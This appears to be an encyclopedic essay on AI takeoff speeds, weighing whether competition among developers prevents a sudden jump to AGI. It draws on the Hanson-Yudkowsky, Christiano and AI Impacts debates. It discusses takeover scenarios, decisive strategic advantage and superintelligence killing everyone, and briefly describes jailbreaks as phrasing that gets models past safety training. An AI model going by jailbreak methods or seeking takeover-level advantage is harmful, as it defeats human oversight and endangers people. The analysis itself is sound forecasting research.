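# Does competition among many AI developers rule out a jump in general capability?

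## What counts as a jump, and why people argue about it

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence have long disagreed about whether AI will match people in general capability through many small improvements or one sudden leap. General capability is a single system's ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones nobody specifically trained it for. Some argue that competition makes a leap unlikely, because when many capable groups try to improve the same thing, somebody will find each small gain before anybody finds a huge one. Others point out that a fairly small change in the brain seems to have carried humans far past chimpanzees, and they see no reason why one step in AI could not do the same. Both sides state their views as probabilities.

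The argument took shape in late 2008, in a long exchange of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* later collected the posts. Hanson expected AI to change the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, with one invention making the next possible over decades. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might go from roughly human ability to something vastly greater in a few years at most, and perhaps in hours ("foom", in the slang of the debate). The two debated again in person in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), which is still the text that most of the later argument refers to. In the same month AI Impacts,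 a research project on the future of AI, published a review of the arguments for a jump. Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay passage by passage in a live chat on 14 September 2021, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is the transcript. The blogger Scott Alexander summarized the exchange in April 2022, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Measuring a jump

A metric is any quantity people use to track progress, such as a benchmark score, a company's revenue, or a bomb's explosive power per kilogram. Its trend is the course it would take if past progress simply continued. The frontier is the best performance any group has reached at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system about as generally capable as a person, though definitions differ in how much capability they require. Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a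 grant-making foundation, uses a demanding definition, an AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity, or jump, as a single advance that pushes a metric substantially above the level expected from past progress. The size of a jump is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. For example, the top rating on a long-running list of chess programs climbed fairly steadily for years, then rose in one step in 2007 by slightly more than it had in the previous five years.

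Suppose the best score on a test has risen by 10 points a year for a decade and now stands at 50. If a new system scores 100 next week, its 50-point gain equals five years of progress at the old rate, so the jump is five years in size. If it scored only 53, the gain would equal less than four months of progress, and nobody would call it a jump.

Many technological metrics grow by a steady percentage, so progress on them is measured in doublings rather than points. Suppose the best score is 10, 20, 40 and 80 in four successive years, and a system scoring 320 arrives immediately afterwards. If the trend is a yearly doubling, 320 is two doublings above 80, so the jump is two years in size. A straight line from 10 to 80 instead puts past progress at about 23 points a year, which makes the same jump more than ten years. AI Impacts admits to using judgment in deciding how to extend the past trend,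 and as this example shows, that choice can greatly change the size of a jump. It calls jumps of more than ten years rare, at least on natural metrics that people want to raise. When it wrote, it had verified around five, knew of several more likely cases, and had not finished looking.

A jump can't be measured in years of earlier progress if the metric starts at zero. When the first Xootr scooter (a brand of kick scooter) left the factory, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. Because the metric had never moved before, no number of years at the old rate would have produced the change, so the jump was infinitely large. AI Impacts sets such cases aside, because every metric that starts at zero has one. The number of AGI systems will also go from zero to one if the first is ever built, and neither side disputes that. They disagree about whether a broader metric will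 jump at that moment, such as the range of work that AI can do or the profit that a given investment can earn. AI Impacts thinks any really important new trait would have to show up in a broader metric that people had already been improving by other means.

Yudkowsky objects that the choice of metric can decide in advance whether something counts as a jump. He told Christiano that AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind beat the world's best Go players, contained only a small amount of innovation over earlier AI, yet broke the trend in playing strength. Whether it was a jump depends on whether one measures new ideas or games won. He grants that some aspect of any process changes smoothly, but denies that it is always the aspect people care about. The claim that "AI progress is continuous" therefore means little without a specified metric.

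### Breaks in the trend, speed, and dates

People in this debate often group together the claims that progress will break from its trend, that it will be very fast, and that AGI will arrive soon. A person can hold any one of them without the others.

A break from the trend can be small. If a metric grows by 1% a year, a jump equal to five years of progress raises it by about 5%, which most people would never notice. Growth can also be dramatic without a break. A metric that doubles every three months is sixteen times higher after a year, and anyone who has fitted the curve can predict the figure. Explaining Yudkowsky's view, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The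 growth rate never changed, and the right metric would show a smooth curve through both years, but people living through the second would have had no sense of a gradual approach.

When AGI arrives is also a separate question from whether it arrives through a jump. Steady progress could reach AGI in three years or fifty, depending on how fast it is and how far away AGI is, and a jump could come next year or next century. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, for example, combines an early date with gradual progress.

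### Slow and fast takeoff

"Takeoff" is the usual name for the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts, he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. But people haven't agreed on which events mark the beginning and end of a takeoff, so two people could look at the same history and disagree about how long it took.

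Christiano proposed a test based on economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. The four years must end before the single year begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because any four-year interval containing the one-year doubling would also show a doubling. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

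A slow takeoff in this sense would still be extremely fast. World output now takes about 25 years to double, by Alexander's figure, which is a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. The one-year doubling that Christiano expects to follow means growth of 100% a year. His scenario counts as slow only because the world goes through an intermediate stage first. In a fast takeoff, as he describes it, growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without an intermediate period at 30%.

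A "slow" takeoff brings large effects sooner than a fast one if both lead to some enormously powerful AI on the same day. In Christiano's picture, the years before that day are already full of upheaval, while in the fast picture they look ordinary. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the enormously powerful AI to come later, which puts their large effects further from 2021. He is right that Christiano's comparison assumes the same end date for both, but the test itself doesn't depend on that assumption.

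Christiano does not treat his prediction as safe. He still gives fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Alexander.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that the test can give a false positive. AI could improve steadily but make up a trivial share of the economy until just before it became transformative, so output would jump even though the technology had not. A reply on the essay's forum page responds with a small model, and working through it shows where the line between slow and fast falls. Suppose that AI can do anything people do, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that human output stays near 100. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output reaches 100, since the total then goes from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1 and the total about 101. Output therefore almost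 doubled over those four years, ordinary growth in human output makes up the small shortfall, and the takeoff counts as slow.

If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins much earlier, when AI output is only 12.5, and takes the total from 112.5 to 225. The total rose by only about an eighth in the four years before that, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. Yet AI output grew at a constant rate throughout, with no discontinuity for AI Impacts to measure. In this model, the line between slow and fast takeoff is growth of about threefold a year. The output test can therefore classify a takeoff as fast because growth is steep, even if there is no break, and someone who thinks competition prevents jumps could still expect a fast takeoff.

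Yudkowsky's own forecast raises another problem for the test. He expects growth to stay around 5% a year until the world ends abruptly, with no stage of 3,000% growth and no four-year doubling beforehand. He expects this partly because he thinks regulators and habit keep useful products off the market, so the economy might show little change even while the technology advanced rapidly. He also thinks world output tends to return to its old trend after a disturbance, but that a sufficiently capable AI could depart from the trend without being pushed back. Thomas Larsen has a more general complaint. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, he lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the concepts he wishes AI safety relied on less, because they have several competing definitions and none seems very natural to him. Where the difference matters, it is better to specify the metric and the interval.

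### What depends on the answer

Weaker systems serve as a warning only if they exist for a while before the strong ones. In a slow takeoff, as Alexander describes it, people will see that something enormous is happening before the situation becomes desperate. They can test AI systems slightly below human level, watch how they behave, and win government support. In a fast takeoff, most people will still be saying that transformative AI is thirty years off when it arrives, and any methods for controlling it will have to work without a trial run. Expecting a slow takeoff is therefore a reason to work now on the capacity to steer companies and governments, while expecting a fast one is a reason to get the technical details right in advance.

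A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses jailbreaks as a current example. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a language model past its safety training. When users find one, the developer patches the flaw in the next version. This works as long as the next version is not much more dangerous than the last. If a single step could produce a system too powerful to modify safely, developers might have to find all such flaws before release.

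Gradual progress is not necessarily safe. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares AI with the first nuclear bomb and the particle collider at CERN, which each had one obvious threshold, so people could demand an argument before anyone crossed it. When danger increases gradually, researchers may take each step without weighing it, and the author guesses, from admittedly very limited examples, that this is the more likely failure. Yudkowsky doubts that people would make good use of a warning. In 2021 he drew a comparison with Covid, when governments had months of notice but moved at their usual pace and did not rush to build more vaccine factories. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the speed of takeoff as irrelevant to the final outcome. On this account,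 a fast takeoff is fairly likely and would leave less time to prepare, but superintelligent AI would kill everyone either way.

The size of a jump may also affect whether one group gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. AI Impacts thinks that such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity, as does any scenario in which everything depends on a single moment of deployment. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* disputes this. Its author describes a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution run ten to a hundred times faster, so a six-month lead would be equivalent to five to fifty years of industrial progress. The author concedes that a key argument in the original essay was flawed and offers a repaired one. Even so, the arithmetic is a reason to be cautious about assuming that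 smooth progress would keep power balanced, since a lead matters more when the whole field is moving faster, though how long it lasts depends on how closely competitors follow.

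## The argument from competition

The case for gradual progress rests mainly on two texts from 2018, a review by AI Impacts and an essay by Christiano. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander describes the essay as reviving some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones. Christiano filled in more of the reasoning in his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky. Neither 2018 text numbers its steps, but written out, the argument has six premises.

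1. Developers will see AGI coming, and many capable groups will spend heavily on raising general capability.
2. A slightly worse version of a system is easier to build than the system itself, so some group will build the worse version first.
3. The slightly worse version is nearly as useful. An AI just short of the most powerful one would bring almost as much economic growth and military strength.
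4. Groups at the frontier have already made the cheap improvements, so each further gain is small or expensive.
5. When people can see a very large payoff ahead, they spend more and more on reaching it, until the cost uses up most of the gain.
6. In the history of technology, jumps of more than ten years of progress are rare on metrics that people want to raise.

Conclusion: general capability at the frontier will probably rise in small steps, and a single advance worth many years of earlier progress is unlikely.

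Most of the other premises depend on the premise about spending. If nobody were looking for the weaker system, it could be possible and useful and still not exist. Likewise, the easy gains at the frontier are gone only if people have been working there. The historical premise is independent of the others because it is based on how other technologies have developed. It would be some evidence even if every proposed mechanism were wrong.

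### The slightly worse version

Christiano writes that before there is an incredibly powerful AI, there will be a very powerful one. On its own this is close to a truism. It becomes an argument when he adds that the very powerful AI would already transform the world, because then somebody has a reason to pay for it as soon as it can be built.

Christiano argues that if a group can raise, say, $20 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train one that would only transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Investors who wait for the $20 billion system give up those profits, and with many investors, somebody won't wait. By the same reasoning, the $10 billion system should have had a $5 billion predecessor, and so on back to systems too weak to repay their cost, so each system is a modest improvement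 on the last. Christiano applies this reasoning to military power too. A group that counts on AGI to dominate its rivals should expect that some rival spent less, earlier, and gained enough of an advantage to take what the group has.

Yudkowsky agrees that a more primitive version of a world-conquering technology should make somebody rich if the technology, the thinking it produces, and its effects on the world all progress smoothly (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He denies that all three do. He also points out that an investor earns nothing from a system that will not do what its owner wants. The argument therefore assumes that developers can direct their most powerful systems about as well as their weaker ones.

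A worse version may be just as general but slower or more expensive. Christiano applies this to universality, the ability to keep learning and reach any level of skill given enough time. He argues that if universality is very useful, designers will accept a slower and more expensive system to get it, so it will appear as early as possible and in a clumsy form. Suppose the first universal system costs $1,000 for an hour of work that an ordinary office worker does for $50. No office would use it, but a firm with a problem worth $2,000 an hour might. Each time the cost falls, more uses become worthwhile, and by the time the system is cheap enough for the office, people have been living with it for years.

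Christiano went further and thought developers could already build a universal AI in 2018. He said they had not done so because it would be very slow and because universality was not important to performance. He did not give his argument for this, which he called too complicated for the essay, and he did not rest his case on the claim. Yudkowsky could not see what it had to do with the speed of takeoff. Presumably the connection is that, if Christiano is right, developers would adopt universal AI as it became faster, without needing a discovery.

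Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, a post on AI Impacts' site, notes that turbojets seem fundamentally capable of driving a car faster than internal combustion engines can. Yet the first turbojet cars to beat internal combustion cars were only a little faster. Their speed was rising more quickly, and it kept rising after they passed the older cars. Grace suggests that people may introduce a new thing as soon as they can do it at all, without waiting until they can do it well. On a graph of car speed, the change appears as a bend in the line, with no jump.

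AI Impacts argues that the ease of copying software may amplify a jump in capability but is unlikely to cause one, even though whoever builds one AGI could soon run a huge number of them. It gives the example of a new audio player, which its makers can copy onto every computer in the world at almost no cost. This causes no jump, because on each computer the new player replaces one that was slightly worse. If human-level AI appeared today with nothing close to it beforehand, copying would spread the change very fast, but the jump would come from the gap between the new software and the old.

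Yudkowsky's main complaint is that a precursor can have nearly all of the technology and almost none of the effect. He asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin, used all but one of its ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. Christiano replied that his claim is about what precursors can do, and that he has no strong view about how much technology they will share with the final system. He argues that if the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, then a system years earlier could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have taken off first.

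This reply makes the premise clearer and more demanding. A shared design is easy to find in hindsight, but whether an earlier system had nearly the same abilities is a matter of fact. Bitcoin and Amazon are hard cases for the premise if the metric is the success of one currency or one firm. They are much less of a problem if it is all electronic payments or all online sales, and Yudkowsky does not claim that either of those jumped.

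### Easy gains at the frontier

Yudkowsky suggested to Christiano that an AI system might fail to work at all until its builders learned of one trick, such as batch normalization, which makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this will happen all the time to individual projects. He does not expect it to happen to state-of-the-art projects, because they "have picked the low hanging fruit".

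Suppose the best system in the world scores 80 on some test, and a weaker group's system scores 20 because the group has never heard of a standard technique. When the group learns the technique, its score may jump to 70 overnight, but the best score is still 80. The leading group has long used the technique, and the next idea it finds may add two points. Only an idea that all the leaders had missed could raise the best score by much, and as more people search, fewer such ideas should remain.

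AI Impacts uses the same logic to question whether more computing power would cause a leap. Some people expect one when developers run a good AI design on far more hardware, since modest differences in brain size seem to go with large differences in ability. But if adding hardware were a cheap way to get outsized gains, it would be surprising for developers to wait until the end to do it. They would already be using enormous amounts of hardware at any given level of performance.

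A newcomer could still overtake the leaders if its method improves faster than theirs. The size of the jump then depends on when the newcomer releases its system. There is no jump if it releases the system while it is still slightly worse than the leader's, and a large one if it waits until it is far ahead. Christiano expects newcomers to release early, and the turbojet cars fit that expectation.

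According to Yudkowsky and Christiano, the gradual view includes two separate predictions about money. The first is that progress on a technology is easier when people have spent little on it than when they have spent a lot. The second is that people will be spending a great deal on every technology relevant to AGI. Christiano uses the first to explain AlphaGo, which he thinks was a leap of only a few years of progress. It came when a large laboratory took over the frontier in Go from an individual programmer. He expects that by the time of AGI, any group hoping for such a leap will face an industry that has invested trillions of dollars in research. In 2021 he estimated that about $10 billion a year was spent on AI research and about $100 billion a year on computer hardware research. The first prediction is about technology and the second is about investors, so a reader can believe one and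 doubt the other.

Rivals do not always move quickly into a profitable market. In the same conversation, Christiano estimated that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold them at a tenfold markup. Yudkowsky remarked that this did not look like the competitive world Christiano described. Christiano replied that Nvidia's lead had not been worth much until then, because it had sold few chips for anything but games, and that he expected competitors to reduce the markup. He also admitted that he had wrongly expected Google to compete harder for this market. His explanation is reasonable, but it implies that rivals can leave a valuable lead unchallenged for years while its value grows.

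### Large payoffs and the effort they attract

Even if the technology improves smoothly, its usefulness might increase suddenly. Boats can get a little better each year until, one year, a boat can reach the next island. AI Impacts calls this a payoff threshold and responds with a hypothetical case about guns.

Suppose guns currently fire bullets at 100 metres per second. Suppose also that a gun that fires at just over 500 m/s is a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under 500, and that extra speed otherwise helps only slightly. A manufacturer who makes the fast gun can charge a hundred times as much for it, so manufacturers will keep putting money into the project until the fast gun costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce as the ordinary one. When it appears, the buyer gets a much better gun at a much higher price.

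| | Ordinary gun | First gun above 500 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet speed | 100 m/s | just over 500 m/s |
| Usefulness | 1 | 100 |
| Cost | 1 | nearly 100 |
| Usefulness per unit of cost | 1 | slightly more than 1 |

Bullet speed has jumped, but value for money has hardly changed. If speed had been rising by 5 m/s a year, the jump equals eighty years of progress. AI Impacts argues that people care more directly about value for money, so it expects economic value to progress more smoothly than technical measures, which is the opposite of what the boat example suggests.

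If the gun's cost falls over time, the size of the jump depends heavily on competition. Suppose that a 500 m/s gun would cost 1,600 units today, and that the cost halves every year as metalworking improves. After four years it costs 100 units, which is what it is worth. If several manufacturers are watching, one of them builds it about then, and usefulness per unit of cost starts at 1 and rises to 2, 4 and 8 over the next three years. Now suppose that nobody notices the opportunity until the tenth year. The gun then costs about 1.6 units, and usefulness per unit of cost leaps from 1 to 64, because six years of halving costs arrive at once. A manufacturer without rivals might produce the same leap on purpose, by waiting until the gun was cheap and keeping the difference between its cost and its worth.

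The mechanism works only if manufacturers know that the threshold exists and roughly where it lies, and if money can bring the result closer. If a 500 m/s gun depended on a discovery that nobody had made, no amount of spending on gun barrels would smooth its arrival. AI Impacts presents the argument as theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it. It adds that it knows of few large jumps in practice, either in technical performance or in things people value directly.

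If AI has a payoff threshold of this kind, the obvious candidate is the point at which a system becomes slightly better than a person, since the whole economy runs on human work. AI Impacts doubts that this is one point, because people differ widely in skill and a machine's advantage over them varies by task, so it would overtake different people at different times on each task. Christiano adds that by the time people drop out of a process altogether, they will be improving its output only modestly, so their departure will not remove a sharp bottleneck. Yudkowsky answered that this is not how engines replaced horses for pulling vehicles, or how Go programs overtook the best human players.

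Christiano also has a rule of thumb for judging, after the fact, whether a result is surprising. He is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost. He is not surprised when the result is worth far less, or even when it is worth ten times the cost, if somebody picked that example because it worked. Suppose that ten projects cost $100 million each, nine produce nothing and one produces something worth $1 billion. The successful project returned ten times its cost, but the field only broke even. A return of ten thousand times the cost would be surprising because no plausible number of failures could account for it, and it would mean that investors had overlooked an enormous opportunity.

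A company's revenue is an imperfect way to apply this rule because competition can hide a jump in value. Yudkowsky noted that when several competitors sell similar products, they may earn much less than the value their customers get.

### How rare large jumps are

The historical premise depends on AI Impacts' list of jumps larger than ten years of progress. The examples named are nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes, and AI Impacts regards only nuclear weapons as arguably very important. It sees no sign in the list that technologies that are very important once mature tend to begin with larger jumps, though it has not searched for such a pattern. The May 2020 version of the page still gives the count as around five.

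AI Impacts counts five jumps but doesn't say on the page how many metrics it reviewed, so the count alone doesn't give a base rate. Five jumps among fifty metrics would mean that one metric in ten had jumped at some time in its history, while five among five thousand would mean one in a thousand. AI Impacts' description of the rate as "extremely low" is therefore a judgment about how many other metrics have moved smoothly. Even if one metric in ten had jumped, the chance of a jump at one particular moment, such as the arrival of AGI, would be modest, because a jump could come at any point in a metric's history. The count does support caution about predicting a jump without some special reason, which is mainly how AI Impacts uses it.

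AI Impacts also excludes metrics that start at zero, convoluted metrics designed to capture a jump, and metrics with details that nobody particularly wants. For example, miles travelled per dollar will change more abruptly for Xootr scooters than for scooters in general, and more abruptly for scooters than for all transport. On the day Apple releases an update to its operating system, the number of people using that version jumps, but the number of people using operating systems does not.

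The most important exclusion is metrics that nobody is trying to raise. AI Impacts' example is the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might rise suddenly if some rich person took an interest. AI Impacts ignores such cases because the underlying technology would not have changed, and because the number would not have jumped if anybody had already cared about it.

The latter reason is circular. If we infer from a jump in a metric that nobody was trying to raise it, no historical case could ever count against the premise. AI Impacts doesn't apply the exclusion that way. Its list includes faster aeroplanes, rocket cars and nuclear weapons, although people were working hard to raise the speed of aeroplanes and the power of explosives. Because the exclusion doesn't remove counterexamples, the premise could turn out to be false, and the scarcity of counterexamples is evidence for it.

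However, the premise is only that large jumps are rare on metrics people are already working to raise, so it applies to general capability only if developers are working to raise general capability. It is also unclear how much effort is enough. Nobody would expect a single hobbyist working on a problem to use up the easy gains. If defenders of the premise can decide how much effort was enough after seeing whether a metric jumped, they can explain away any jump. To make the premise testable, they would have to set the required level of effort before looking at the history.

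AI Impacts said it would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress included at least one substantial jump on a metric that had been a focus of some prior effort. A possible example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which some people had told AI Impacts was a jump in the ability of one system to play several games. AI Impacts had not investigated whether it was, or whether anyone had worked on that ability before.

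Effort may not guarantee smooth progress. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a reply to Christiano, argues that a process that always moves in the direction of fastest improvement is more likely than a random one to find a sudden steep rise, if the problem contains any.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the argument to explain. Armies had wanted more explosive power per kilogram for centuries, so the metric was not neglected. Yet the first bombs, in 1945, increased it by far more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

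Grace attributes the jump to physics. Earlier explosives released chemical energy, and she estimates that atomic nuclei typically store about a hundred thousand times more energy for the same mass. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and gunpowder 3. The table she uses has no entries between the highest figure for chemical energy, 142 (compressed hydrogen), and the lowest for nuclear energy, about 584,000 (the radioactive decay of tritium).

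That gap alone would not have forced a jump. Turbojets also had higher potential than the engines they overtook, but they started out only slightly better. The first nuclear weapons could in principle have been so inefficient that they exploded like weak chemical bombs. Grace argues that the chain reaction ruled this out. In a nuclear explosion, neutrons from splitting atoms split other atoms, and the process keeps going only if there is enough material close together, the critical mass. She concludes that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for hundreds of years and put a little effort into weapons every year, they would never have seen a bomb slightly better than TNT.

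A commenter on the post objected that engineers can make very small nuclear weapons. The American Davy Crockett had the force of only 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from poor-quality plutonium can blow itself apart before releasing much energy. Another commenter replied that Grace was probably writing about power per kilogram, and that by this measure the Davy Crockett is much more like other nuclear weapons. The second commenter added that the objection matters only if a weak bomb would have been much easier to build at the time, since a small bomb that costs as much as a large one makes no practical difference. Neither commenter showed whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build.

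Physicists mostly came to think nuclear weapons plausible from about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's national output on them. Grace estimates that the first bombs were very roughly as cost-effective as older weapons, meaning that a given sum could buy a similar amount of destruction. AI Impacts relies on the same comparison when it says that nuclear weapons jumped in explosive power per unit of mass but "not obviously so" in cost-effectiveness. As in the gun example, the technical metric jumped while value for money changed little.

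Her explanation of the match resembles the gun example. She suggests that the United States could have built the bombs much more cheaply but was willing to pay for speed, and kept paying until they were no better value than ordinary weapons. About half the money spent on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bombs, went to enriching uranium by several methods at once, and other countries' later programmes cost much less. Grace calls her guesses speculative. If they are right, only the war kept cost-effectiveness from jumping. A peacetime government might have worked more slowly and built its first bombs for far less, and cost-effectiveness would then have jumped as well.

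Nuclear weapons therefore support the payoff argument to a degree, but they count against any general claim that metrics people care about do not jump. Smooth progress in one metric may also be little comfort if another jumps. In 1945 a commander had to reckon with the destructive power a single aircraft could carry, whatever each unit of destruction had cost. If general capability behaved like explosive power per kilogram, while the return on AI investment behaved like cost-effectiveness, a single system could be far more capable than any before it even if the economic forecast held.

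### How firm the conclusion is

AI Impacts finds the arguments for a jump in general capability uncompelling, "but not decisively so", and treats the question as open because many thoughtful people disagree.

Yudkowsky and Christiano records a similarly guarded view from Christiano. Yudkowsky asked why he insisted on an industry investing trillions, when chip companies invest only hundreds of billions and it is already very hard to make transistors 50% better than those of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Christiano agreed that pulling ahead is hard at that level of investment, though it "could still happen". He thought competition in AI would be fiercer than in chips, because the payoff from beating TSMC is tiny compared with the payoff from AGI. Yudkowsky pointed out that TSMC did lead its rivals despite all that investment, as Intel had before it. Such leads show that one group can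 get ahead despite heavy competition, but they don't necessarily involve a jump, since a company can stay a year or two ahead while the frontier moves steadily.

Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at one in three, but that includes takeoffs without a jump. He described conditions that would move his view towards Yudkowsky's. One is a leap in spending, for instance if the world had spent $100 billion on AI research in its entire history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. Earlier groups would have had no chance to use up the gains that such sums can buy, so a large advance might arrive all at once. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people will not or cannot use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the systems can do, and then suddenly start. In both cases the sudden change is in human effort, and capability could still rise smoothly with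 effort.

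## Whether competitors will be working on the right path

Heavy spending on AI makes progress towards AGI smooth only if some of the money goes to the approach that produces AGI. An industry could spend a trillion dollars and still leave that approach to one small team. Christiano's argument therefore depends on which approaches competitors pursue as well as on how many competitors there are, and Yudkowsky gives this as one reason he finds the forecast of gradual progress fragile.

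### A world without secrets

On 15 September 2021, the day after his live commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky objected that the gradual forecast assumes nobody will have any secrets about how to build AGI by the time it can be built (near the end of Yudkowsky and Christiano). He took the idea of a secret from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses the word for a fact about what would work that people could know but few do know or believe. Thiel thinks people have to believe in secrets before they will try to innovate, because if everything is either common knowledge or permanently unknowable, there is nothing to look for.

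His test for a world without secrets is that nobody can spend $1 billion on computing power for the key path before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. This requires a wide variety of powerful groups to know which path leads to AGI and how profitable it will be, to be able to act on that knowledge, and to have been acting on it since the opportunity first appeared.

These figures fairly reflect Christiano's own reasoning, in which somebody can profitably raise half the sum six months earlier. If the sum halves with every six months back in time, his argument implies that when a group first spends $1 billion on the approach that works, somebody else will have spent $100 million on the same approach about twenty months before. Nobody could check this from the industry's total spending, because $100 million is too small to show up in it.

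Yudkowsky says the prediction would hold in dath ilan, a fictional world he has written about. Its people are clever and its economy is in equilibrium, so somebody there would have worked out how much fast vaccines would earn in a pandemic and built the factories in advance. On Earth, nobody had mRNA vaccine factories waiting for Covid, though the profits were foreseeable.

The two men resumed the argument on 20 and 21 September, joined by Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy. *Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky* is the transcript. Yudkowsky pointed out that share prices were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, although he had been reading about those troubles for several weeks. Far more people trade shares than build AI systems, and trading is much easier to start. He asked why investment in AI should be early and smooth if even traders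 react late and abruptly.

Christiano replied that the fall was 1.5% over a weekend, after a drift of 2.5% during the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky answered that a movement of about 2% was close to noise, and that he had meant the wider swings in assets more closely tied to Evergrande. Even on his reading, the example shows investors missing something for weeks, while a group with a secret about AGI would need it to last long enough to build a large lead. But an AI company can keep its most promising experiment to itself, whereas anybody can read about a property company's debts.

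Yudkowsky rejects the default assumption that the crowded path leads to AGI. Anyone who says that competitors will be on the right path is claiming to know roughly what that path is, and he wants to hear how they know it. He can imagine that AGI lies further along a road whose first steps were once secrets, made a few people rich, and have since attracted dozens of competitors. He finds it a little harder to imagine that it lies in the exact direction everyone is already heading. In the history he knows, someone usually had to depart from the popular forecast, though he allows that historians may simply prefer to write about those cases.

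### The Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky's main historical example is the aeroplane. In 1903 companies were spending heavily on better ways to travel, but mostly on railways and ships. Two brothers with a bicycle business built the first aeroplane that worked. On a graph of all spending on transport research, the Wright Flyer would have been too small to see. Yudkowsky says the same of the first atomic pile, built in a squash court at the University of Chicago, compared with all military research. He thinks many technologies begin as unprecedented prototypes inside a big field, because the thing worth investing in was not at the centre where everybody was competing.

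Christiano accepts this history but denies that it supports Yudkowsky's argument. He says the Wright brothers had almost no competitors because a machine like theirs wasn't worth much. Airplanes had to get far better before they mattered, and as they improved, aviation became an industry with many competitors. The number of passengers crossing the Atlantic did not jump in 1903. The two men came to describe their difference as "innovation vs industry". Christiano thinks innovations start small and become more like industries as they grow, so many competitors are involved by the time an innovation has a large effect.

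He also challenged Yudkowsky to name technologies other than nuclear weapons that arrived with the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky expects from AI. His own comparisons include computers, semiconductors, cars, trains, rockets, solar panels, genome sequencing and aeroplanes. Both men therefore use aeroplanes as evidence, Yudkowsky citing the first flight and Christiano the decades that followed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one analogy with another and can reach whatever conclusion it wants.

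The Wright brothers could not have made the Flyer a hundred times more powerful by adding engines. Yudkowsky expects that once somebody has a working general AI, they can make it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips. If he is right, the period when the new technology works but is still weak, which lasted decades for aeroplanes, could last only as long as it takes to get the chips. If a larger version needs years of engineering, as larger aeroplanes did, competitors will have time to catch up.

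### AlphaGo

The two disagree most concretely about AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky places it within the field of "Better Software", where companies were investing billions. Several small groups were building game-playing programs for the prestige, but he says no other medium-sized team, with about fifteen people and a large company's specialised chips, was building a system like AlphaGo.

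Christiano thinks software is the wrong field to count. He attributes AlphaGo's quick progress to a large laboratory taking over from lone programmers, such as the one who did most of the work on Zen, an earlier Go program. To apply the example to AGI, Yudkowsky would have to say that few people will be working on AI that gives its owner enormous power, which is a stronger claim than saying that competitors will be looking in slightly the wrong place.

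Almost any surprise can look like the work of a lone team in an empty field if one defines the field narrowly enough afterwards. Christiano avoids this by defining the field by its goal, such as winning at Go or making money, and asking how much people were spending to reach it. People already spend heavily on most of the goals they hope to reach with AGI. Defining the field this way makes his claim testable, but it also leaves the claim vulnerable to cases where many groups spend heavily on a goal and all choose the wrong method.

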